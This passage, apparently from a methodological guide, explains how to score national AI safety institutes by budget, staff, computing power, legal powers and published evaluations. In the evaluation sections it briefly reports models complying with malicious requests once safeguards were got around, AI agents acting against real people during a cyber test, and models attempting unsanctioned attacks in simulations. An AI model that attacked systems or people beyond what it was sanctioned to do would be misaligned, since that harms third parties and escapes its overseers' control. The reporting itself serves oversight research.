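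Converting budgets at purchasing-power rates probably still overstates how many specialists an institute can hire. The rates reflect the prices of ordinary goods and services, but an expert in testing AI models can often take a job abroad or with a foreign company. Pay at the British and American institutes already looks similar. According to The New York Times, British staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. NIST budgeted either $143,913 or $169,279 for each of the technical posts it requested.

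Market rates are the better default for this small group of institutes, and the researcher can use the mixed conversion to check whether any country's position changes much. The researcher should also use one fixed exchange rate per currency for the whole series. Otherwise a fall in the pound would look like a loss of British testing capacity.

### Budgets of the other institutes

Public figures are sparser for the other five jurisdictions on the 2024 list by Araujo and colleagues. They took most of these figures from a think tank survey and the Canadian one from a speech by the deputy prime minister. As in the table of dates, a dagger marks a commonly cited detail that still needs checking against an official document.

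| Jurisdiction | Published sum | What it is | Yearly figure | Official source to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million | Announced in April 2024, over five years† | C$10 million† | Department of Finance speech of 7 April 2024 and the federal budget |
| European Union | €46.5 million | Money to set up the AI Office | None | European Commission budget |
| Singapore | $37 million | Money to set up the Digital Trust Centre in 2022 | None | Documents of the centre's government funders |
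| Japan | Unclear | | None | Accounts of the host agency |
| France | Unclear | | None | Accounts of the member organisations |

Only the Canadian sum can be converted to a yearly budget, and only if the five-year period is right. Canada would then have promised about US$7 million a year at 2024 exchange rates, not far below the American appropriation. The United States was the second country in the world to have an institute, while Canada had no visible one for most of 2024.

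The European and Singaporean sums are for setting up an organisation, so dividing them by an arbitrary number of years would produce annual figures that only look comparable. Singapore's government awarded its money two years before the centre took on its safety mandate, so most of it may have paid for other work.

For jurisdictions that joined the list later, the main danger is confusing the institute's budget with that of a national AI programme. Governments often announce the two together, and the programme's budget is usually far larger. The data should include a sum only if an official document assigns it to the institute by name. How to score an institute without such a sum is a missing-data problem.

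### Counting technical staff

Staff numbers indicate testing capacity more directly than budgets do, because people design the tests and interpret the results. The best figure to record is the number of filled technical posts on a given date, in full-time equivalents. One full-time equivalent is one person working full time for a year, so two people who each work half the year count as one.

Counting posts can overstate the number of staff. NIST requested 34 new posts for the American center but expected them to provide only 25 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2027, because filling them would take time. In fiscal 2025, the agency's AI work as a whole had 81 posts and 67 full-time equivalents, so counting posts would have overstated its workforce by about a fifth.

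NIST also listed the new posts by title, so we can separate technical staff from the rest. Five of the 34 posts are for a program manager, a management analyst and three support workers. The other 29 include research scientists, evaluation scientists, data scientists, two specialists in offensive cyber operations and three IT specialists. The IT specialists might run tests or maintain office computers, so the technical share is between 76 and 85 percent, depending on whether they are counted.

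Other institutes rarely publish this much detail. The table gives the main public figures, again with a dagger for those that need an official source.

| Institute | Number | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | More than 100 | 2026 | Technical staff |
| Britain | Roughly 100 | May 2026 | All employees |
| EU AI Office | More than 125† | 2026 | All staff |
| United States | Around a dozen | Autumn 2024 | All staff |
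| United States | Less than a third of the British number | July 2026 | All staff |
| Japan | About 23† | Unclear | Probably all staff |
| South Korea | Unclear | | |

The two British figures conflict. The institute lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately from its "100+ technical staff", so its total must be higher than 100. The New York Times probably applied the technical number to the whole organisation when it reported "roughly 100 employees". "100+" is also only a minimum, and it could stay on a website for years while the real number rose to 150 or some staff left.

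The EU AI Office appears to have more staff than the British institute, but probably fewer technical staff. To have more than 100 technical people out of about 125, the Office would need a technical share of at least 80 percent. That is close to the share among NIST's planned posts, but it would be surprising for a regulator, which also needs lawyers and people to deal with companies' compliance. The Commission would have to publish how many people work in the Office's technical units to settle this.

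The American center's current staff size is known only roughly. Transformer wrote that the British institute had more than three times as many staff, so if the British figure was about 100, the center had at most 33 people. The center's $11 million base is 19 percent of NIST's AI funding, and the same share of the agency's 93 AI posts would be about 18 people. Either estimate would mean that the center had grown since 2024 while its regular funding stayed the same, so a staff series would show growth that an appropriations series would miss.

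Funding new posts adds little capacity if nobody accepts them. The Associated Press reported that people had left the center and that it had lost two directors in 2026, one within days of his appointment and the other after a few months. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. The broader House bill would let the center pay "critical technical experts" above the usual government limits.

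Employees are only part of an institute's workforce. Secondees are on loan from another employer, which may still pay their salaries. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the American center takes on guest researchers as well as federal employees. Contractors may work on one test and then leave. The fairest method is to count each of these people by the share of the year they spend on the institute's work, and to record who pays them.

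For institutes built from existing organisations, such as those of Canada, France and India, an index should likewise count only the time staff spend on the institute's work. If 20 of a university laboratory's 200 researchers spend a quarter of their time on that work, the laboratory adds five full-time equivalents. China's association would score very high if the index counted all of its members' staff, even though it does no testing of its own.

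### Computing power in accelerator-hours

Institutes use specialised chips, called accelerators, to run models and to train small ones for research. An accelerator-hour is one such chip running for one hour. Researchers can use this unit to compare an institute that owns its chips with one that rents them, as long as they also adjust for chip speed. An hour on a chip twice as fast as the reference chip counts as two accelerator-hours.

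The conversion depends on how the institute gets its computing power. The examples in the table are invented.

| Source of computing power | Example | Accelerator-hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | 100 chips, busy 60 percent of the time | 525,600 |
| Time on a public supercomputer | 5 percent of a machine with 5,000 chips, busy 80 percent of the time | 1,752,000 |
| Cloud spending | $2 million at $4 per hour | 500,000 |
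| Company credits | $2 million for the use of a company's models | No direct conversion |

For chips that an institute owns, the calculation multiplies the number of chips by the 8,760 hours in a year and by the share of that time in which they are busy. Without that share, idle time would count as computing power. For public machines, the calculation needs the share that the institute actually gets. Converting cloud spending into hours requires a price per hour, and because prices tend to fall, the same budget usually buys more time each year.

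Credits are the hardest to convert to accelerator-hours. A company usually gives them as a sum of money to spend on queries to its models. The price of a query includes the company's profit and the cost of developing the model, and the company rarely reveals how much chip time a query uses. Credits also limit the recipient to that company's products. They should appear in the data at their stated value, separately from accelerator-hours.

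The British institute gives the most information about its computing power, but not enough to calculate a yearly value. It reports "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of computing power in national programmes, the AI Research Resource and a planned supercomputer. That is the value of machines that many other researchers will share, and the institute does not say what fraction it uses. Entering the full £1.5 billion in an index would value the institute's computing power at 23 times its annual budget. If the machines lasted five years and the institute used 5 percent of them, its share would be worth £15 million a year, but both numbers are guesses.

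Priority access could also become more valuable without any new decision about the institute, because the government plans to expand the AI Research Resource's capacity twentyfold, according to Civil Service World. For now, the safest approach is to record that the institute has access to national machines and leave the number of hours blank.

In October 2026 the Treasury announced up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for the new AI Biosecurity Lab, not for the AI Security Institute. The lab will also get £100 million in public money. If an AI safety institute accepted credits on that scale, a measure that excluded them would miss much of its computing power, but including them would raise its score for depending on the companies it tests.

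NIST's request does not list the American center's computing separately, but it allows a rough upper estimate. The planned increase includes $1.8 million for equipment, $1.9 million for communications, utilities and similar charges, and $2.1 million for outside services. Spending all $5.9 million on cloud time at the invented price of $4 an hour would buy about 1.5 million accelerator-hours. The real number must be much lower because those lines also cover ordinary office costs, although another $3.0 million for research contracts could include some computing.

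Computing power may have to stay out of the main score until more institutes report it. Leaving it out does limited harm, because a small institute can test a company's closed model with little hardware. The model normally runs on chips that the company owns or rents. An institute's own chips matter more for testing models that anyone can download and for original research.

### When the budget already pays for staff and computing

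An institute's budget pays for most of its staff and some or all of its computing power, so an index that adds the three together counts the same money more than once. In the increase that NIST requested, the $5.1 million for salaries and benefits would raise the American center's score once as part of the budget and again as 25 extra staff. Each of those dollars would add more to the score than a dollar of the $3.0 million for research contracts, which would count only as part of the budget.

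A hypothetical institute has a cash budget of $10 million, from which it pays 30 staff and buys cloud computing time. It also has five secondees paid by their home agencies, and free time on a public supercomputer.

| Resource | Value | Already in the cash budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash budget | $10 million | |
| 30 employees | $6 million | Yes |
| 500,000 accelerator-hours of cloud time | $2 million | Yes |
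| 5 secondees | $1 million | No |
| 1 million free accelerator-hours | $4 million | No |

The correct total is $15 million, not the $23 million that comes from adding every row, because the $10 million cash budget already covers the employees and the cloud time. The total should start with the cash budget and add only what somebody else pays for, so the data should record who pays for each resource.

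The rule produces a single figure in dollars, which is useful for comparing total resources but doesn't show what an institute does with them. If the score is meant to show how much testing an institute can do, using staff and accelerator-hours directly and leaving out the budget is better. Grants to outside researchers can then be a separate indicator. Because most computing figures are missing, staff would be the main indicator of resources, and the budget would be used to check the staff figure or replace it where none exists.

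Some researchers may still want all three indicators in the index, since they contain different information. Britain's institute has five to nine times the American center's money but perhaps only three times its staff. If all three are included, their combined weight should reflect their overlap. If budget, staff, computing, legal powers and evaluations were weighted equally, the three resource indicators would determine 60 percent of the score.

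The overlap is useful because it can expose mistakes. The British institute's planned £60 million comes to at most £600,000, or about $800,000, for each technical employee. NIST's requested increase comes to about $640,000 for each additional full-time equivalent. The two figures are close enough to suggest that neither budget is badly wrong. If someone had entered the £240 million as a single year's money, the British figure would have been £2.4 million per technical employee, which should prompt a check of the dates.

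## Scoring legal powers

An institute with the money and staff to test a model may still lack the legal power to make a company hand the model over or fix what the testers find. Laws are public, so legal powers are easier to check than budgets, but a researcher still has to decide how to score each provision.

### A five-item checklist

The simplest method is to ask five yes-or-no questions about the law in force on a given date. Each yes adds one point, so an institute scores between 0 and 5.

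| Item | Question |
|---|---|
| Founding in statute | Does legislation name the body and give it tasks? |
| Documents | Can it demand documents from a developer, with a penalty for refusing? |
| Testing | Can it test a model without the developer's consent? |
| Orders | Can it order changes to a model or restrict its release? |
| Fines | Can it fine a developer? |

Bills score nothing until they become law, just as the budget figures exclude money that has only been requested. Voluntary testing agreements also score nothing, because a company can leave them. Powers that belong to an institute's parent department are harder to code, and should count only if the law gives the institute a part in using them. Otherwise the American center would get credit for export controls because the bureau that runs them is in the same department.

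The testing item matters mostly for closed models. Anyone can download an open model and test it, with or without legal powers.

### The EU AI Office under the AI Act

In the table, the EU AI Office gets all five points, based on the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. It had only one point until 2 August 2026. The scores here and below are illustrative readings of the law, not published ratings.

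| Item | Article | Before 2 August 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding in statute | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Documents | 91 | 0 | 1 |
| Testing | 92 | 0 | 1 |
| Orders | 93 | 0 | 1 |
| Fines | 101 | 0 | 1 |

The last four items apply to companies that provide general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a "systemic" risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can ask for the source code or for access through the company's programming interface. Officials cannot seize a model, so in practice testing "without consent" means the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

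Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally "requests", but the Commission can fine providers that ignore them under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

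A yes-or-no score leaves out some limits on these powers. Models that were on the market before August 2025 do not have to comply with the Act until August 2027. The Act's duties also apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, so it is less clear how far the Office can insist on testing a model before release. The British and American institutes do such testing by agreement.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Office's legal score then rose from 1 to 5 in a day, although it had no more testers than before. According to the personal website veda.ng, the Office was still recruiting about 40 contract staff for enforcement in August 2026.

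A stricter coder could give the Office fewer points. Article 92 names the Office, but Articles 91, 93 and 101 give their powers to the Commission. Article 88 requires the Commission to entrust the work to the Office. The Commission also created the Office by its own decision before the Act became law. With half a point for each of these four items and a full point for testing, the total is 3.

### The British, American and Japanese institutes

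The British, American and Japanese institutes all score 0. None has regulatory powers. The British and American institutes also lack a founding statute, and the Japanese one is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency. According to Transformer, nobody in the American government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the American institute.

South Korea's institute would probably get one point, because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for such a body.† The powers to investigate and fine companies belong to the science ministry.† (The daggers again mark details that still need checking, here against the text of the law.)

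The American score could rise without the center gaining any power over companies. If Congress enacts H.R. 9363, the center will get a point for being established by statute. Transformer expects the bill to make the center's present work more stable, because a hostile administration would find it harder to close the center. The bill also calls for a study of whether the center should have more authority.

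The broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, is harder to score. It would have the center license the private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. None of the five items covers a power over auditors, so a coder would have to add a sixth item or give half a point under the item on documents.

### Lessons from indices of agency independence

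Political scientists have long scored agencies from their founding laws, although they usually measure an agency's independence from politicians rather than its power over companies. Gilardi's 2002 article *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* adapts an earlier index of central bank independence. It sorts its questions into five groups: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over its money and organisation, and its regulatory competences. Each answer gets a value between 0 and 1. A head with a term of more than eight years scores 1, for example, and one with no fixed term scores 0. The index is then an average of averages:

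formal independence = (G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + G₄ + G₅) / 5

Here each G is the average score of the questions in one group. The formula weights the groups equally, so a question's weight depends on how many others are in its group. A question alone in its group determines a fifth of the total, while one of six determines a thirtieth. The five-item checklist avoids this problem by having no groups, but it still gives founding in statute the same weight as the power to fine.

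Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, use a statistical model instead of fixed weights. They treat independence as a hidden trait and infer it from the pattern of provisions in each agency's law, much as an examiner might infer ability from the pattern of right answers. In its simplest form, such a model is:

probability that agency j has provision i = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

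θⱼ is the agency's independence. bᵢ is the level of independence at which half of agencies have the provision, and aᵢ measures how sharply the provision separates more independent agencies from less independent ones. The model also gives a margin of error for each agency. But it needs many agencies with varied laws, and AI safety institutes don't provide them. Among the four institutes scored here, only the EU AI Office has any of the last four powers, and it has all of them. The data therefore cannot show which power is the most informative.

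Both indices measure the law, and an agency's actual independence can be quite different. Maggetti (2007), in *De Facto Independence after Delegation*, compared the formal independence of regulators in western Europe with their independence in practice, both from politicians and from the companies they regulate. Using fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each agency a degree of membership in a category such as "independent in practice", he found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The agency's age, its membership of European networks of regulators and the number of political actors able to block a change in the law helped to explain the difference.

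The American center shows why this matters for AI safety institutes. The Associated Press describes it as "an independent division of the Commerce Department". But Transformer reports that the White House removed its director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, within days of his appointment, and that the administration was responsible for the center's silence about its assessments of models. These events did not change the center's legal score, which was already 0.

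### Whether powers are part of capacity

A score of 0 may reflect a deliberate division of labour rather than a weakness. Governments designed the first institutes to test models and left regulation to others. Araujo and colleagues argue that the institutes could stay quick because an agency that makes no decisions about money, welfare or appointments needs fewer procedures to show the public that it is fair. On this view, the British institute should not lose points for lacking the power to fine, since regulation was left to other bodies.

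British experience gives this argument some support. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American center. The British institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. The two institutes have the same legal score, so legal powers cannot explain why the British one appears to have more influence. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the American center, which could have given companies findings that they did not publish.

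The argument for scoring legal powers is that an institute has less effect if nobody has to act on its findings. veda.ng argues that only enforcement changes what a developer does in a given week, and that the British and American institutes test models by invitation while companies keep to their own schedules. One agency can also both test and regulate. The Associated Press points out that the American road safety agency crash-tests cars and sets national safety standards.

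The disagreement is partly about what capacity means. If it means the ability to find out what a model can do, the powers to demand documents and to test without consent belong in the score, because they determine what testers can examine. The powers to restrict a release and to impose fines matter mainly after the test, except when they are used to enforce access. If capacity means the ability to reduce risk, all four powers belong in the score. A researcher should choose one meaning before scoring.

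### American release decisions in 2026

In June 2026 the American government restricted the release of two companies' models. Only one of these decisions had legal force, and the government's testing center was not in charge of either.

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Officials had acted on an Amazon researcher's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Reddie (2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note, calls the order the first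 known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The center, in the same department, seems to have tested the model only days before. Chris Fall, its head at the time, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the center's evaluations had little influence, and that the decision resulted from a struggle among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders.

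The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later that month had no legal force. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science policy, asked the company to release the model only to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company confirmed that it had acted at the government's request and objected to making such a process permanent.

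The center had a more visible role in the wide release of GPT-5.6 in July. It ran additional tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company then got a "green light" from the government. A White House official rejected that description, saying "no such permission is required or granted". The tests may have helped satisfy officials, but there is no public evidence that the center could have stopped the release.

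The official was relying on an executive order of 2 June. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the order called for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It also ruled out using the framework to create mandatory licensing. But ten days later, the Commerce Department was controlling access to Anthropic's models through export licences. When it eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, it told Anthropic by letter that a list of trusted partners would no longer need a licence. The Commerce Secretary then wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

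Later American measures would add no points to the center's score. In September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House promising audits and third-party evaluations, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as voluntary. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force called reporting AI incidents a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays other outlets' reporting, notes that there were no details of monitoring or penalties. The voluntary testing framework could give the center a larger role, but the White House had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

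### Three ways to handle powers in an index

Including powers in the capacity score gives a single number that reflects both testing and enforcement. With the present data, though, the last four items only distinguish the EU AI Office from the other institutes scored here, so adding them is close to giving the EU a bonus. The weighted curve would also jump on 2 August 2026 for reasons unrelated to testing. How much the bonus changes the ranking depends on the weight given to powers.

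**Scoring the whole national system** respects the division of labour by crediting a country for powers held by any of its agencies. The United States would get at least two points, one for restricting a release and one for the fines that its export control law allows. But it is unclear how far that law covers AI models. Reddie points out that export controls are designed for things that cross a border, while people anywhere can use a model that stays on American computers. Before June 2026, a careful coder might have given the United States no point for orders. The method would also credit the country for a power that it used with little regard to its institute's tests.

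National systems also overlap in Europe, where France and Germany have their own institutes and the AI Act applies in both countries. If each got the AI Office's five points too, the index would count the same powers three times. The researcher would have to assign the powers to the EU alone, because its AI Office holds them.

**Reporting powers separately** keeps a change in the law from looking like a change in the number of testers. However, it produces no overall ranking, and some readers will look only at the capacity score. It is still the best default for studying the spread of institutes, because a government's decision to build a laboratory can have different causes from its decision to regulate. The separate table should list each of the five items, with the date the power took effect and the agency that holds it. Another column can record known release decisions and whether the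 institute tested the model, which would show the difference between the British and American institutes better than their scores of zero.

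## Counting published evaluations

Published evaluations show some of the work an institute has done, while its budget, staff and legal powers show what it could do. Evaluations therefore help to distinguish a small working institute from a symbolic one. An institute that employs thirty researchers but never reports on a model may be doing little testing.

However, the number of evaluations an institute publishes also depends on developers, who often control access to their models, and on its government, which has to let it publish. In 2026 the American center was reportedly told to stop publishing, and the British institute had trouble getting access to some new models. Either problem can lower the count even if the institute loses no testers or skill.

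### What qualifies

A publication should count as an evaluation if it names a model, describes how the institute tested it and reports the results. The description must include the type of task and preferably the number of attempts, but it can omit some details, because instructions for drawing out a dangerous capability could help an attacker.

This rule excludes guidance, new testing software and partnership announcements. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a request for public comment on draft guidance about measuring uplift, the extra help people get from a model. The guidance isn't itself an evaluation, though it could improve many later ones.

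Reports published jointly by several institutes need two counts. In the count of each institute's own work, every partner gets full credit. In the world total, the partners should share one point, because otherwise a report by ten institutes would add ten points.

If an institute tests the same model again in the same area within a year, the new test should update the existing entry. The British institute first reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and tested a newer version in May. Both go into one entry here, although treating each version as a separate model would give two. If two institutes test the same model, their tests count separately because the second is an independent check.

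Some findings appear only in a system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model. These findings belong in a separate column because the developer decides what to print. The British institute's findings that Transformer noted appear in two system cards, one for GPT-5.6 and one for Mythos and Fable, and the institute's own list has no separate evaluation of those releases. Including the two system cards would raise the British count for 2026 from 5 to 7.

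The count should also exclude incident reports. In 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests, and it later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned attack. Such disclosures are valuable, but counting them would reward an institute for having accidents.

### The British and American counts

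Eleven British and American publications satisfy these rules. The British ones come from the AI Security Institute (AISI) *Blog*, which runs from February 2024 to 26 October 2026. The American ones come from the center's evaluation pages and its news list at NIST. A dagger again marks a detail that still needs checking.

| Published | Institute | Models | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|---|
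| November 2024 | Both | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Several areas, including biology and cyberattacks† |
| December 2024 | Both | OpenAI's o1 | Several areas, including biology and cyberattacks† |
| September 2025 | United States | Three DeepSeek models | Capability, cost, security, censorship |
| November 2025 | Britain | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early Opus 4.5 | Misalignment (acting against users' intentions) |
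| December 2025 | United States | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship |
| April 2026 | Britain | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyberattacks |
| April or May 2026 | Britain | GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks |
| May 2026 | United States | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost |
| July 2026 | Britain | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattacks |
| July 2026 | Both | Kimi K3 | Cyberattacks |
| September 2026 | Britain | GPT-6 Astra | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |

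The yearly totals below give each partner full credit for a joint report. They are this reference's own tallies.

| Year | All posts on the British list | British evaluations | American evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 33 | 1 | 2 |
| 2026 | 41 | 5 | 2 |

Most of the 97 British posts cover research methods, software, grants or agreements with other bodies. A researcher who counted posts would see steady growth, but the number of evaluations fell in 2025 and then rose sharply. A separate list of publications on AISI's website has 33 dated entries for 2025 and 2 for 2024, so the institute's research was not shrinking when evaluations fell.

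The British totals are minimums because they are based only on the models named in a post's title or summary. An early 2026 test of seven language models on simulated cyberattacks would probably qualify if its full text were considered. A set of results from May 2024 covers "leading AI models", but its summary doesn't name them.

### Japan, Singapore and the joint exercises

It is unclear how many evaluations the Japanese and Singaporean institutes have each published on their own, so a researcher should leave both cells blank rather than enter zero. Japan's institute has published guides to evaluation and to red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.† The guides do not meet the counting rule, but they fit the institute's plan to use tests built elsewhere.

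Both countries have also worked through the international network of institutes. In November 2024 Singapore, Britain and the United States ran a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1.† A second exercise, which included Singapore and Japan, tested models in ten languages.† In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

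These exercises belong in their own row, with one entry for 2024 and one or two for 2025, depending on whether the models in the agent exercise are named. Crediting every member in full would make a small institute that translated some prompts look as productive as the one that designed the test. The network's February and July 2026 publications cover good practice and open questions in evaluation, so they add nothing to the count.

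### The assessment of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. According to The New York Times, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one kind, "capture the flag" challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at that level.

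The other test used simulated networks. In one of them, The Last Ones, taking over a company's network requires a chain of 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the network's ordinary computer systems, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial ones.

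The institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. The institute could not tell whether well-defended systems were at risk, because the simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the scores may understate its ability.

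Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones alone could be due to chance, since 3 successes in 10 attempts give a standard 95 percent interval of about 7 to 65 percent for the true success rate. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress.

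### American reports on Chinese models

All three reports that the American center published alone are about Chinese models. This focus is partly political, since President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 directs the center to research and publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. When evaluators used a common technique to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

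NIST's shorter report, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, found that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind leading American models. In the report's censorship test, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in response to questions in Chinese, and with 7 percent in English.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that the center published in May 2026 shows why independent tests are useful. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models that were about two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), which used nine benchmarks, some of them not public, found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The center had chosen the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look worst.

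The British institute tested the same model and GLM-5.2 in July and found that on cyber tasks they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The American figure also covers mathematics, science, software and reasoning, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### The halt to publication

In May 2026, the Trump administration began to limit what the center made public. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the center test models before release. The announcement was removed from the department's website within a week, as CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported.

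Unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said that in June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the executive order of 2 June. They said the center was still testing models internally. Two sources told Transformer the same in July.

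Members of both parties objected. In a letter on 30 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center resume publishing research, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd (2026) argued that more research from the center would help American developers of models and benchmarks.

The halt wasn't complete, as the two institutes published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It finished in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. The British institute's involvement may have made publication easier, but no public evidence confirms this.

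Some content also disappeared from the reports. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained in August that the center no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). His letter linked this to the center's lack of stable leadership (Khanna, 2026). But the May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which predates the reported halt, already had no censorship section.

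The yearly count shows almost none of this. With full credit for joint work, the American center published two evaluations each year from 2024 to 2026. Only a monthly count would show that it published nothing alone after May. Even then, the lower output would reflect the government's restriction on publication, not a loss of the center's ability to test. The date of the reported halt should therefore appear next to the count.

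### Access to unreleased models

The British institute depends on voluntary agreements with developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and in September 2026 it became clear that a foreign government could interfere with them.

Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an American official defended the request as the policy for "every new frontier model" and said the government wanted to secure its own systems first.

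The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had already withheld one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which was available only to certain American organisations. He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described Anthropic's latest decision as its second refusal in about a month to submit a model.

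In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name them all, and he warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology should be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is, The Indian Express reported. It is therefore unclear whether the institute regained access to every model it had asked for.

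The dispute had no visible effect on the count at first. AISI published its report on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, days after the news of the American request, because it had tested the model earlier. In simulations, Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than OpenAI's previous models did. A loss of access might take months to lower the number of reports.

A lasting restriction would reduce Britain's count more than America's, because six of the eight British evaluations cover closed models. Four of the six American ones cover models that were open or about to become so, and testing an open model needs no permission. If the Americans merely test first, the British may still publish as many reports, but too late to influence a launch. The data should therefore record whether each test took place before release and whether it needed the developer's help.

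### Secrecy

Withholding results can be sensible. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, recommends that the two institutes share evaluation standards and software with the rest of the network by default. She would usually keep pre-release results private until the model is released, because a leak could damage trust with developers or help rival states. After release, she would decide case by case. Detailed methods also need care, since they might teach others how to draw out a dangerous capability. These risks are at least as great when the information is published.

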